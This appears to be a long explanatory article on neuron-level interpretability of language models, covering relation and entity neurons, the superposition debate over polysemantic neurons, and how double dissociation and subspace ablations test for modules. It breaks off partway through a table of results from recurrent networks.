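To answer "Who is Obama's wife?", a model needs to represent the relation as well as the person. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* mainly concerns relations, such as a person's mother or a company's chief executive. For each of 12 relations, the researchers ranked units in two Llama 2 models by how well each unit distinguished prompts about that relation from prompts about other relations, and took the top 3,000.

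Their units include the two inputs to each gated neuron and the coordinates of the MLP's output, so not all of them are neurons in the sense used here. The smaller model has 835,584 units, so 3,000 is about 0.4 per cent of the total. Most of the selected units were in the middle layers.

The researchers then set the units to zero and tested the model on 50 facts per relation, all about subjects that had not appeared in the search. Accuracy fell clearly for most relations, whereas zeroing 3,000 random units made little difference. Because the subjects were new, the units can't just have been responding to particular people or companies. Zeroing units found with English prompts also lowered accuracy in most cases on questions in German, Spanish, French, Chinese or Japanese.

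The number of units that mattered varied widely between relations. Zeroing only 50 units reduced the model's accuracy at identifying a star's constellation from 80 to 50 per cent, but it still got about 20 per cent of people's occupations right after 50,000 were zeroed. The paper suggests that relations with fewer possible answers depend on fewer units, which would fit these results because there are fewer constellations than occupations.

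Much of the effect was cumulative. Across the 12 relations, the smaller model answered 103 questions correctly with 1,000 units set to zero but incorrectly with 3,000 set to zero. When the researchers zeroed only the additional 2,000, the model failed on 25 of the 103. For the other 78, neither group was necessary on its own, as in the earlier example of two neurons that could each produce the right answer.

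Many units also served more than one relation. The sets for "mother" and "father" shared 2,053 of their 3,000 units, though the search also used many of the same people for both relations. The sets for "occupation" and "sport position" shared 297, while two random sets of that size would share about 11. Some units interfered with other relations: zeroing the units for a company's chief executive slightly improved accuracy on the location of its headquarters. The search therefore found groups of units that matter more for one relation than for others, not a single neuron for each relation.

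Some of Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons may also have tracked relations. Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of Ireland and France, shared an average of 1.23 knowledge neurons out of about four, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations.

### Access and storage

A neuron can be essential for recalling facts about an entity without storing any of them. Removing it may block recall even though the facts remain elsewhere in the model. Yona and colleagues interpret the neurons they studied as points of access to facts that many other components hold.

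The design of a transformer partly supports this view. Because a neuron's vector w is fixed, the Obama neuron pushes the stream along the same line whether the question is about his wife, his birthplace or his party. The choice between "Michelle" and "Hawaii" must come from components that combine information about Obama with information about the question.

This doesn't show where the facts are. The vector w might only identify Obama, with later MLPs adding the facts about him. Or w might already contain several facts in different directions, with later attention heads selecting the relevant one. Suppression and injection would give much the same results in both cases.

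One could test these explanations by injecting the Obama neuron while setting the later MLPs' outputs at that position to their averages. If the model could still name Obama's wife, the neuron's own vector would probably contain that fact. If it could not, but its other abilities were intact, the later MLPs would be the more likely source.

In a second experiment, researchers would suppress the Obama neuron and ask the model who the 44th president's wife is. A correct answer would show that the model could still retrieve the fact without the neuron. A wrong answer would be harder to interpret, because the model might first identify the 44th president as Obama and then need the same neuron to retrieve his wife's name.

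Yona and colleagues' attempt to change one fact about Obama also suggests that his neuron can't control individual facts separately. They wanted the model to name a different wife but still answer correctly about his birthplace, party and vice president. They trained a new vector to add to the whole hidden state at his name, rather than adjusting the neuron, and penalised changes to the other answers. This was a single case, but it fits the idea that the neuron helps the model find Obama and that the separate facts about him depend on many more dimensions.

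## Whether a neuron has one job

In Qwen2.5-7B, Yona and colleagues' search found the same neuron for Madrid and for Atlético de Madrid. That neuron may have two jobs, one for the city and one for the football club, or it may just recognise the word "Madrid", which matters to both. For several years, many interpretability researchers thought that a typical neuron responded to many unrelated things, which would make it almost pointless to study neurons one at a time. During 2026, several groups argued that this view was wrong, and others disputed their evidence.

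### The argument against reading single neurons

The pessimistic view depends on four claims.

1. A language model needs more concepts than it has neurons. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and its training text probably mentions more people, places and organisations than that, before counting any other kind of concept.
2. Training therefore gives each concept a combination of neurons instead of a neuron of its own, and the combinations overlap. This does little harm, because only a few concepts are present at any one point in a text.
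3. Each neuron then belongs to many combinations, and the concepts they represent need have nothing in common.
4. A single neuron's activation therefore can't show which concept is present, so researchers have to find the combinations first.

The second claim is the superposition hypothesis. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates it with two neurons that represent five concepts. In the version below, the concepts are evenly spaced around a circle, and the neurons can take negative values, as gated neurons can.

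| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0 |
| Anger | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Chess | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Korean text | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Tax | 0.31 | −0.95 |

A later component can test for a concept by taking the dot product of the two activations with that concept's row. If only Paris is present, the result is 1 for Paris, 0.31 for anger and tax, and −0.81 for chess and Korean text, so a threshold of 0.5 picks out only Paris. But someone who studied neuron A alone would find it positive for Paris, anger and tax, and would see no common theme.

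The scheme fails when certain concepts occur together. The activations for Paris and chess add up to 0.19 and 0.59, which give 0.19 for Paris, 0.19 for chess and 0.62 for anger. The threshold therefore misses Paris and chess and falsely detects anger. If each concept appears on one token in a thousand, independently of the others, Paris and chess coincide on only one token in a million, so a network could represent the extra concepts with only occasional mistakes.

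*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites the team's earlier experiments on small artificial networks, where superposition arose in training if the concepts were rare in the data. It also describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, requests to web servers and Korean text. The team concluded that the neuron was the wrong unit to study, and used sparse autoencoders to break the model's 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features.

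Two measurements from 2023 supported them. Nick Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, that the median neuron in that one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which meant the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. Also in 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used language models to describe neurons automatically. About 1.7 per cent of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

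Automated description usually uses two models. One reads passages on which a neuron fires and writes a description, and the other predicts the neuron's activations from that description alone. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the score. For the Llama neurons that Arora and colleagues studied, an earlier project had generated 20 descriptions per neuron and kept the one that gave the best predictions. A low score may mean that the neuron has no theme, that the first model missed the theme, or that the second model predicted badly. The 1.7 per cent therefore depended on both the neurons and the 2023 tools.

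### Sharing a neuron for other reasons

A neuron can respond to unrelated things without any superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the token after A perfectly but must split its prediction evenly among three tokens in the other contexts. Its average prediction error, or loss, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training would therefore favour the neuron that fires on both A and B.

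They found the same thing in practice when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out overlapping combinations, but the neurons still had mixed responses.

The directions a network uses to represent concepts can also cause mixing. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a network with three dimensions and three concepts, "noun", "singular" and "animal". There are enough dimensions for each concept to have its own, but the network could represent the concepts just as well along three other perpendicular directions. Each dimension would then respond to a mixture of all three. In MLP neurons, the nonlinear function reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

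These examples cast doubt on superposition as the explanation, but they don't make the neurons easier to interpret. Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers misinterpreted the best-known mixed neurons. The most famous one, in the 2014 image classifier InceptionV1, responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report by 高 (2026), gives details of this reanalysis. The neuron also responds to the pointed faces of foxes and to V-shaped jets of water from fireboats, while round shapes such as balls and wheels make its activation negative. This is good evidence for the new label, because "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect a response to fireboats.

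高 also describes a direct test of what happens when a network has too few neurons. Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Each of the 10 neurons stayed readable and covered a broader concept, whereas superposition predicts that they would become jumbled. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each detected curves at a particular angle.

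This result is a problem for the second claim in the argument, at least in this layer. But curves at different angles fit easily into one sensible category. The result may not carry over to a language model with too few neurons to represent Paris, tax and Korean text separately, because no similarly sensible category covers all three.

### Counting jobs

For language models, Cammarata relies mainly on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The audits counted poles, which are the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation. About 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7 per cent had two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

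A count of whole neurons would probably give a lower figure. If each pole had a 90 per cent chance of having one job, regardless of the other pole, only 81 per cent of neurons would have one job at each pole. Even those neurons could have two jobs, one at each pole, unless the poles represented opposites, such as V shapes and round shapes.

The figure also depends on what counts as one job. In Cammarata's example, one researcher might count closely related idioms in two languages as a single concept, while another might count them as two. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be recognised in different contexts. They allow for concepts that people cannot interpret, so a neuron with no obvious theme might still have one job. Their definition doesn't settle how broad a concept can be, since "curves" and "curves at 30 degrees" would both qualify.

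Cammarata thinks the exact percentage matters less than why a neuron responds to several things. Under superposition, the grouping is close to arbitrary. Cammarata argues instead that neurons grow by "recursive generalization", adding responses related to the ones they already have. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last responses would call the neuron polysemantic.

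A long enough chain of associations can connect almost anything, so finding one afterwards is weak evidence about a neuron. In an illustration that 高 relays, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers spreads to other yellow objects, then to dogs in fields of flowers and finally to broccoli. The order in which a neuron acquires its responses is better evidence, and Cammarata reports watching neurons grow in this way during training. A stricter test would show people what a neuron responds to early in training and ask them to pick from a list what it will respond to next. If they did no better than chance, the chains would explain very little.

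### Weak activations

The number of jobs a neuron seems to have also depends on the cut-off below which activations are ignored. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates, more weakly, on stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. The made-up figures below show how much the cut-off can matter.

| Activation | Subject of the text | Tokens | Average activation | Total activation |
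|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 6 | The *Titanic* | 100 | 8 | 800 |
| 2 to 6 | Other voyages | 400 | 3 | 1,200 |
| 0.5 to 2 | Steam engines and other technology | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |

At activations above 6, this neuron responds only to the *Titanic*. Across all its activations, the ship accounts for 4 per cent of the tokens and 20 per cent of the total activation. Cammarata reports that about 97 per cent of the neurons in some small samples are not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations are counted.

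Whether it is fair to leave out the weak activations depends on how much they affect the model's performance. Tigges and colleagues, who work with Cammarata at Goodfire, found that removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raises its loss by 2.9 per cent, which supports concentrating on the strong ones in that model. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of groups of neurons called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to a few of them.

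In November 2026, a group writing as inneratom-ai extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai, 2026). They allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that every token passes through every neuron.

In all four families of dense models, larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, from roughly 37,000 to 1.3 million.

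| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These results weaken the case for ignoring most activations. In the largest Gemma 3 model, a researcher could leave out at most the weakest 78.5 per cent of activations without raising the loss by more than 2.9 per cent, and some of the remaining activations would probably be in the range where a *Titanic* neuron responds to steam engines. But the results don't show that any neuron has more than one job. A large model could need more neurons per token because its neurons have narrower jobs, with several specific neurons replacing one general one.

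Even in the model that Tigges and colleagues used, the share of neurons depends on which ones are counted. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 per cent, and left intact an additional expert that processes every token. With that expert included, inneratom-ai calculate that about 18 per cent of the active neurons were still in use. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12 per cent of them.

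The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. Suppose a neuron responds to any verb ending in "-ing", but its expert receives only tokens from recipes. Its top examples will be "baking", "frying" and "chopping", and it will look like a cooking neuron. To test this, inneratom-ai took two mixture-of-experts models and replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups made by k-means, a standard clustering method. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, which means that much of their apparent selectivity came from grouping the tokens.

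They have not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Its router depends much less on which token it is routing, so the effect could be smaller in this model. Researchers have also found selective neurons in dense models, which have no router, so the objection should not be given too much weight in general.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

If a neuron has one job, a short description should be enough to predict what it does. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents study neurons and describe them, then tested the descriptions in three ways.

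In the first test, a judge model read a description of the neuron and a passage, and predicted whether the neuron would fire. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the comparison passages were random text. This is a fairly easy test, since most random passages have nothing to do with a neuron for Colorado. Passages about Utah or Wyoming would be harder to tell apart from those about Colorado. As with rare names, the judge's predictions of firing would also be much less reliable on ordinary text if the neuron rarely fired. If it fired on 10 passages in 10,000 and the judge was right about 95 per cent of each kind, fewer than 2 per cent of its predictions that the neuron would fire would be correct.

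The second test is more demanding because it measures an effect on the model. The researchers removed a neuron, then replaced its activations with values that another model had predicted from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73 per cent of the damage that perfect predictions would have undone. For example, if removing the neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and perfect predictions would have undone 0.08 of that, the description would have undone about 0.058. A description that covered only one of a neuron's several important jobs would probably do worse.

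In the third test, agents used the descriptions to write new text, some of which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions had identified something that activates the neurons, but a description can pass this test even if it covers only the strongest of a neuron's several responses.

Tigges and colleagues divided each neuron's activity into modes, according to which earlier components made it fire and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One exception is a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

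*DUNE* (2026) examines three neurons in layer 16 of the smallest Gemma 3 model, each of which responds to more than one kind of text. Neuron 139 responds to code that styles web pages and to conversational prose. Neuron 331 responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and neuron 543 to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The paper's method splits each neuron into about 20 narrower units, such as one for sports scores or one for cell biology.

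Three neurons chosen as illustrations can't show how common such mixtures are, and a model with 270 million parameters may have more of them than a large one. But a high automated interpretability score doesn't guarantee that a neuron has one job. Neuron 543 scored 0.93, the highest of the three, although it responds to two very different kinds of text.

A neuron that seems to have one theme in one dataset can have another elsewhere, so the choice of texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the Goodfire researchers used and suggests harder ones, including gibberish, prompts that try to get round a model's safety training, and invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Descriptions are most useful if they still work on unfamiliar text, because people are least able to guess what a model will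 do there.

### What a neuron writes

The argument for superposition began with what makes neurons fire. Shone and Dunlap instead studied what neurons add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

They translated each neuron's output vector w into words with the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens measures how small changes to the hidden state at a given layer affect the model's later processing, averaged over many positions in many texts. This average gives a fixed conversion from any vector at that layer to the words it makes more likely. A neuron would be contributing one concept if its w translated to "John", "Johnny" and "Jon", but two if it translated to "John"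 and "tax".

The 1 per cent figure is only as reliable as this translation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add a lot of noise to the average, and they developed a version of the tool that mostly discards those positions. The J-lens is also designed to detect concepts that the model is ready to put into words, so it may miss other parts of w, such as one that carries grammatical information.

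The words "at once" also limit the result. A gated neuron that contributed "chess" when it added w and "tax" when it subtracted w would have two jobs, but it would never contribute both at once. So more than 1 per cent of neurons could have two jobs even if the result is correct.

The number of jobs a neuron has can depend on whether we look at its inputs or its outputs. One neuron makes the model more likely to write "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel author. It has two unrelated jobs if we go by what makes it fire, but only one if we go by its effect on the output.

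The second description seems better, with some reservations. The two subjects share this neuron because both involve the same word, whereas Paris and tax shared one only because they rarely occurred together. The neuron is also in one of the model's last layers, where choosing the next word is a natural role. But "John" is one concept only in the sense of being one name. The neuron clearly doesn't represent a particular person or thing, because the program and the Gospel writer are different entities.

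Testing the neuron on other Johns would help decide between the two descriptions. If it also fired when the model was about to name John Lennon or John Adams, its job would be to help write "John". If it fired only for the program and the Gospel writer, it would be more accurate to say it had two jobs with the same output. One could also remove the neuron and ask the model what John the Ripper does. If the model could still explain the program but had trouble naming it, the neuron would be involved in producing the name, not in recalling facts about the program.

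Cammarata describes the reverse problem with the *Titanic* neuron. Some of its apparently unrelated responses came just before the word "boat". The tool that labelled them used only the preceding text, so it missed the connection.

Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what made them fire and what they added to the hidden state, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' vectors to the hidden state steered the model about as well as trained methods. Neurons that worked this well would be hard to find if all neurons were arbitrary mixtures. This is evidence that some neurons are clean, but it doesn't show that most are, because the researchers could pick the best ones for each purpose.

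### Neurons working together

The last step of the pessimistic argument was that researchers have to find the hidden combinations before they can understand how a model does anything. Arora and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing circuits made of neurons with circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. The task was subject-verb agreement, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each size of circuit, they kept the highest-ranked units and set the rest to their average activations. They then calculated

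faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms, C is the circuit on its own, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every unit set to its average. If the logit difference is 3 in the whole model, 0.2 with every unit at its average and 2.72 with the circuit alone, then faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also did the reverse, setting the circuit to its average and keeping everything else, to check that the circuit had not left out anything important.

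About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures, and sparse-autoencoder features on the same MLP layers did not need noticeably fewer units. With the usual ranking method, which estimates each unit's effect by averaging over ten steps between two inputs, features had done somewhat better than neurons. Ranking the neurons with a method called RelP closed the gap. RelP replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations for the given input and needs only one calculation.

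This removes one of the main reasons for preferring learned features, at least for this task. But it doesn't show that each neuron has one job, because a neuron that matters for verb endings could also be among the top 200 for dozens of unrelated tasks without making the circuit any larger.

Arora and colleagues came closer to testing individual jobs. They asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Amplifying, weakening or reversing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capital of a different state.

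Some neurons' descriptions don't closely match their group labels. One neuron in the "Dallas" group has a description that is mainly about Houston, and one in the group for saying "Austin" is described as responding to words ending in "un". These neurons may have broader jobs than the circuit diagram shows, or the automated descriptions may be poor. The other 234 neurons also affected the answer, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

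Describing neurons therefore falls far short of understanding a model. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of leading models' inner workings. Hilton could be right even if 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, because a list of jobs doesn't explain how hundreds of neurons combine to produce an answer.

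Shone and Dunlap found a similar division when they switched off neurons involved in recalling facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to that fact. Each neuron was fairly easy to interpret, although none held the fact by itself.

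## What makes a group of components a module

If a model recalls a fact through many neurons, those neurons might form a separate unit, called a module, or they might be part of machinery that the model also uses for everything else. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) compares the general idea of a module to modular furniture and stereo systems, in which each part makes a somewhat independent contribution to the whole. Researchers have also given the word at least three narrower meanings, and a group of neurons can fit one without fitting the others.

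### Mental, structural and functional modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave an influential account of mental modules in 1983. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), he listed nine typical features, including speed, automatic operation and innateness, and counted a system as modular if it had most of them to an appreciable degree.

One feature is domain specificity, which means that the system deals with a narrow range of inputs, such as faces. Another is informational encapsulation, which means that the system can use only its input and its own store of information while it works, not whatever else the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines seem to differ in length because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, so the system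 that judges length doesn't seem to use the measurement. Fodor regarded encapsulation as more or less essential. Later theorists were less strict, and Barrett and Kurzban count any functionally specialised mechanism as a module.

A sentiment circuit could be domain-specific, but a transformer's design makes encapsulation unlikely. Every attention head and neuron can read whatever earlier layers have added to the residual stream, so only its own weights can keep other information out. We could test this with a verbal version of the illusion, in which a prompt explains that the reviewer always writes "wonderful" to mean "dreadful". If the circuit still treated "wonderful" as positive while the model answered other questions about the reviewer correctly, the circuit would be encapsulated in at least this respect. An entity neuron in one of the first layers is more likely to pass such a test,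 because few components can have added anything to the stream by then.

A structural module is a group of components with dense connections inside the group and few to the rest of the network. In a transformer, all components share the residual stream, so their connections differ mainly in strength. One neuron is strongly connected to another if the vector it adds to the stream closely matches the other's input weights. A sentiment circuit whose heads mostly pass information to one another could therefore be a structural module to some degree. A set of entity neurons is a less likely candidate, because there is little reason to expect strong connections between, for example, the Obama neuron and the Paris neuron. Each seems to work with later components that recall facts.

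A functional module is a group of components that supports one function and that researchers can disrupt without harming other functions. Both a sentiment circuit and a set of entity neurons could meet this definition, but the function has to be clear. The Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B is a candidate module for Obama, since suppressing it damaged recall of facts about Obama but not about Trump. For the whole set of entity neurons to be a module for entities, suppressing all of them would have to damage recall of facts about entities in general and leave tasks such as arithmetic unharmed.

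A network's structure doesn't reliably show whether its parts have specialised functions. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) reports experiments on networks made of sub-networks, with different numbers of connections between them. Functional specialisation increased as the connections became sparser, but a network could have moderately high structural modularity and almost no functional modularity. Only extreme sparsity reliably produced specialised parts. A diagram of a sentiment circuit's connections therefore can't replace an experiment that tests what happens when the circuit is damaged.

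### Why damage has to work both ways

Suppose that removing a group of neurons lowers a model's accuracy on sentiment from 90 to 60 per cent but leaves its accuracy on subject-verb agreement at 95 per cent. This doesn't establish that the group is a sentiment module, because it might support both tasks. If agreement is easier, the model could lose much of what it uses for agreement and still choose the right verb. Davies gives a similar example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, in which a patient can read common words but not rare ones. The obvious explanation is that rare words are harder, not that the brain has a separate system for them.

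In 1955, another neuropsychologist, Hans-Lukas Teuber, proposed looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part harms the first function and spares the second, while damage to another part does the reverse. If removing a different group of neurons harmed agreement and spared sentiment, then sentiment being harder could no longer explain both results.

Two patients with memory problems show how much the reverse case can add. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could repeat six digits but could not form new long-term memories. This fitted the main theory of the 1960s, in which information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, because HM seemed to have lost only the later stage. KF, who had damage to a different part of the brain, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. When Shallice first heard about KF, he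 said that this was theoretically impossible. Together, the two cases favoured a theory in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the store that holds digits.

Opposite patterns can still be misleading if researchers compare the wrong numbers. The made-up figures below describe one system that supports both tasks.

| Damage to the shared system | Accuracy on sentiment | Accuracy on agreement |
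|---|---|---|
| Mild | 75% | 95% |
| Severe | 60% | 52% |

As damage increases, performance on sentiment declines steadily, whereas performance on agreement survives mild damage and then collapses. The model is therefore better at agreement after mild damage and better at sentiment after severe damage. This resembles a double dissociation, but severe damage is worse for both tasks. Shallice's remedy, as Davies describes it, is to compare each task across the two kinds of damage and require that one kind harm sentiment more than the other does, while the other does more harm to agreement.

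No single resource can produce that crossover, provided that having more of the resource never makes either task worse. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof. If sentiment is worse after intervention 1 than after intervention 2, intervention 1 must have left less of the resource. But if agreement is worse after intervention 2, intervention 2 must have left less, which contradicts the first conclusion.

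But a crossover does not prove that there are two modules. Davies treats double dissociation as evidence for the best available explanation, though other explanations may also fit. For example, sentiment and agreement could both use the same two parts of a network, with sentiment relying more on one and agreement more on the other. Partial damage to each part would then produce a crossover.

*Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes a small network that Plaut and Shallice trained to read 40 words aloud by way of their meanings. Cutting connections from the letters to the next layer mainly impaired abstract words, while cutting connections to a group of units that refined the meanings mainly impaired concrete words. Both parts of the network helped with both kinds of word, but to different degrees. Bullinaria thinks the remaining disagreement is about whether to call these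 parts modules, and that avoiding the word altogether might reduce confusion.

Chance can also produce a double dissociation. In small networks, a few units or connections can matter so much that random damage harms one task or the other almost arbitrarily. Bullinaria reports that these apparent double dissociations disappeared in larger networks, where each unit contributed little. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, similarly found them in a network with a single mechanism, and explained them as the two tails of a bell curve. A researcher who removed 1,000 random sets of neurons and reported only the two with the most opposite effects could get an impressive result for the same reason. The researcher should choose the sets in advance or retest them on new data.

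Damage can also fail to reveal modules that exist. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and concludes that double dissociations typically will not reveal a system's modules. Separation may be a matter of degree. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) compares damaged language models with people who have aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury or disease. Damage could isolate circuits for functions such as grammatical fluency, but the patterns of impairment were highly entangled.

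### From specialised parts to a module

The case for a sentiment module can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Certain parts of the model respond selectively to sentiment.
2. The model's behaviour on sentiment tasks depends on those parts.
3. Removing them spares the model's other behaviour.
4. They work mainly with one another.

The conclusion is that these parts form a module for sentiment. Each of the four premises needs its own evidence because any one can be false while the others are true.

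Comparing activations across varied texts, including neutral texts on the same subjects, can show whether a group of components responds selectively. But a module does not have to respond selectively. For example, a group of neurons could be equally active on every text and supply a constant signal that only the sentiment circuit uses. Removing the group would disrupt only sentiment processing, even though the signal itself is not specific to sentiment.

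To show that a model's behaviour depends on a group of components, researchers have to ablate the group and check whether other components can take over its role. The behaviour does not depend on the group if its components track sentiment and exchange information with one another but no later component uses their output. Removing them would then leave other tasks intact only because it would change nothing. Intact performance on other tasks is therefore evidence for a module only if the same ablation harms performance on sentiment.

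To test whether other behaviour survives, researchers need to run the same ablation on a wide range of tasks, preferably with a second group of components that shows the reverse pattern. Han and colleagues run such tests in both directions across 46 tasks. A group could respond only to sentiment and still fail this test. For example, if a model uses sentiment to choose between "and" and "but", or to predict whether a character will accept an invitation, removing the group would harm performance on both tasks. Whether that counts against a sentiment module depends on which tasks belong to the function. Researchers need to decide this before they see the results, because otherwise they could explain away any unexpected damage by broadening the function.

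Researchers can test whether the parts work mainly with one another by patching individual connections and comparing the effects of those inside the group with the effects of those that leave it. For example, ten neurons might each recognise a different positive word and directly raise the logit of "great". Together they could satisfy the other three premises without exchanging information, but they would then be a collection of parts with the same effect rather than a mechanism with internal organisation.

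A group of components is a functional module if a behaviour depends on it and disrupting it leaves other behaviour intact. Selective response is not required, but it helps researchers find candidates. Strong connections within the group support the further claim that it is a structural module. Even together, these findings would not establish a module in Fodor's sense, because none of them concerns encapsulation, which is a limit on the module's access to information elsewhere in the system.

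### Modules that single neurons do not reveal

The candidate modules so far have been groups of neurons or attention heads. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that functions can be separable even when every neuron contributes to several of them. Two functions can share all their neurons and still occupy separate subspaces, which researchers can damage one at a time. Whether functions are separable is a different question from superposition, which concerns how concepts share neurons.

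Saha and colleagues start with h, the list of activations at one layer, and convert it into a new list of the same length:

z = Qh

Here Q is a grid of numbers that defines how to mix the old activations into new ones. They divide z into a block for function A, a block for function B, and a residual block for everything else. To remove function A, they set its block to zero and convert the result back into ordinary activations. There are three levels of modularity, depending on what Q may do:

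| Level | What Q may do | What success would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Reorder the activations | Different neurons support the two functions |
| Orthogonal | Rotate the space, keeping all lengths and angles | The functions occupy subspaces at right angles |
| Linear | Also stretch and skew the space, within limits | The functions occupy separate subspaces at any angle |

The levels are nested because every reordering preserves lengths and angles, and every rotation is an invertible map (one that loses no information). The limit at the linear level is on the condition number of Q, which is the most Q stretches any direction divided by the least.

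A network with two neurons shows why the level matters. Suppose it needs a number a for one function and a number b for another, and stores them as

neuron 1 = (a + b)/√2 and neuron 2 = (a − b)/√2.

Later components can recover a by adding the two neurons' values and dividing by √2, and b by subtracting neuron 2's value from neuron 1's and dividing by √2. If a is 4 and b is 2, the neurons have values of 4.24 and 1.41.

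| What we delete | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Recovered a | Recovered b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.24 | 1.41 | 4 | 2 |
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | 4.24 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The direction for a | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 | 2 |
| The direction for b | 2.83 | 2.83 | 4 | 0 |

Deleting either neuron corrupts both numbers, so a researcher who tested one neuron at a time would conclude that the functions were inseparable. Deleting the direction for a, which runs diagonally between the two neurons' axes, removes a and leaves b exactly as it was. The functions are therefore modular at the orthogonal level but not at the unit level. (Strictly, Q here rotates the space and reverses one axis, which makes no difference to the result.)

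If the directions for a and b were 40 degrees apart instead of 90, no rotation could align each with its own axis. A linear map that also skewed the space could do this, so the functions would be modular only at the linear level.

### What happened in recurrent networks

Saha and colleagues tested these levels by damaging recurrent networks with 256 units. They scored each pair of functions with a double dissociation index:

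index = max(smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop, 0)

The intended drop is the accuracy lost on the function an ablation targets, and the unintended drop is the accuracy lost on the other function. In one experiment, the network received both motion and colour information, and a signal indicated which to report. The table gives average accuracy over ten networks, using subspaces from the linear level.

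| What the researchers removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

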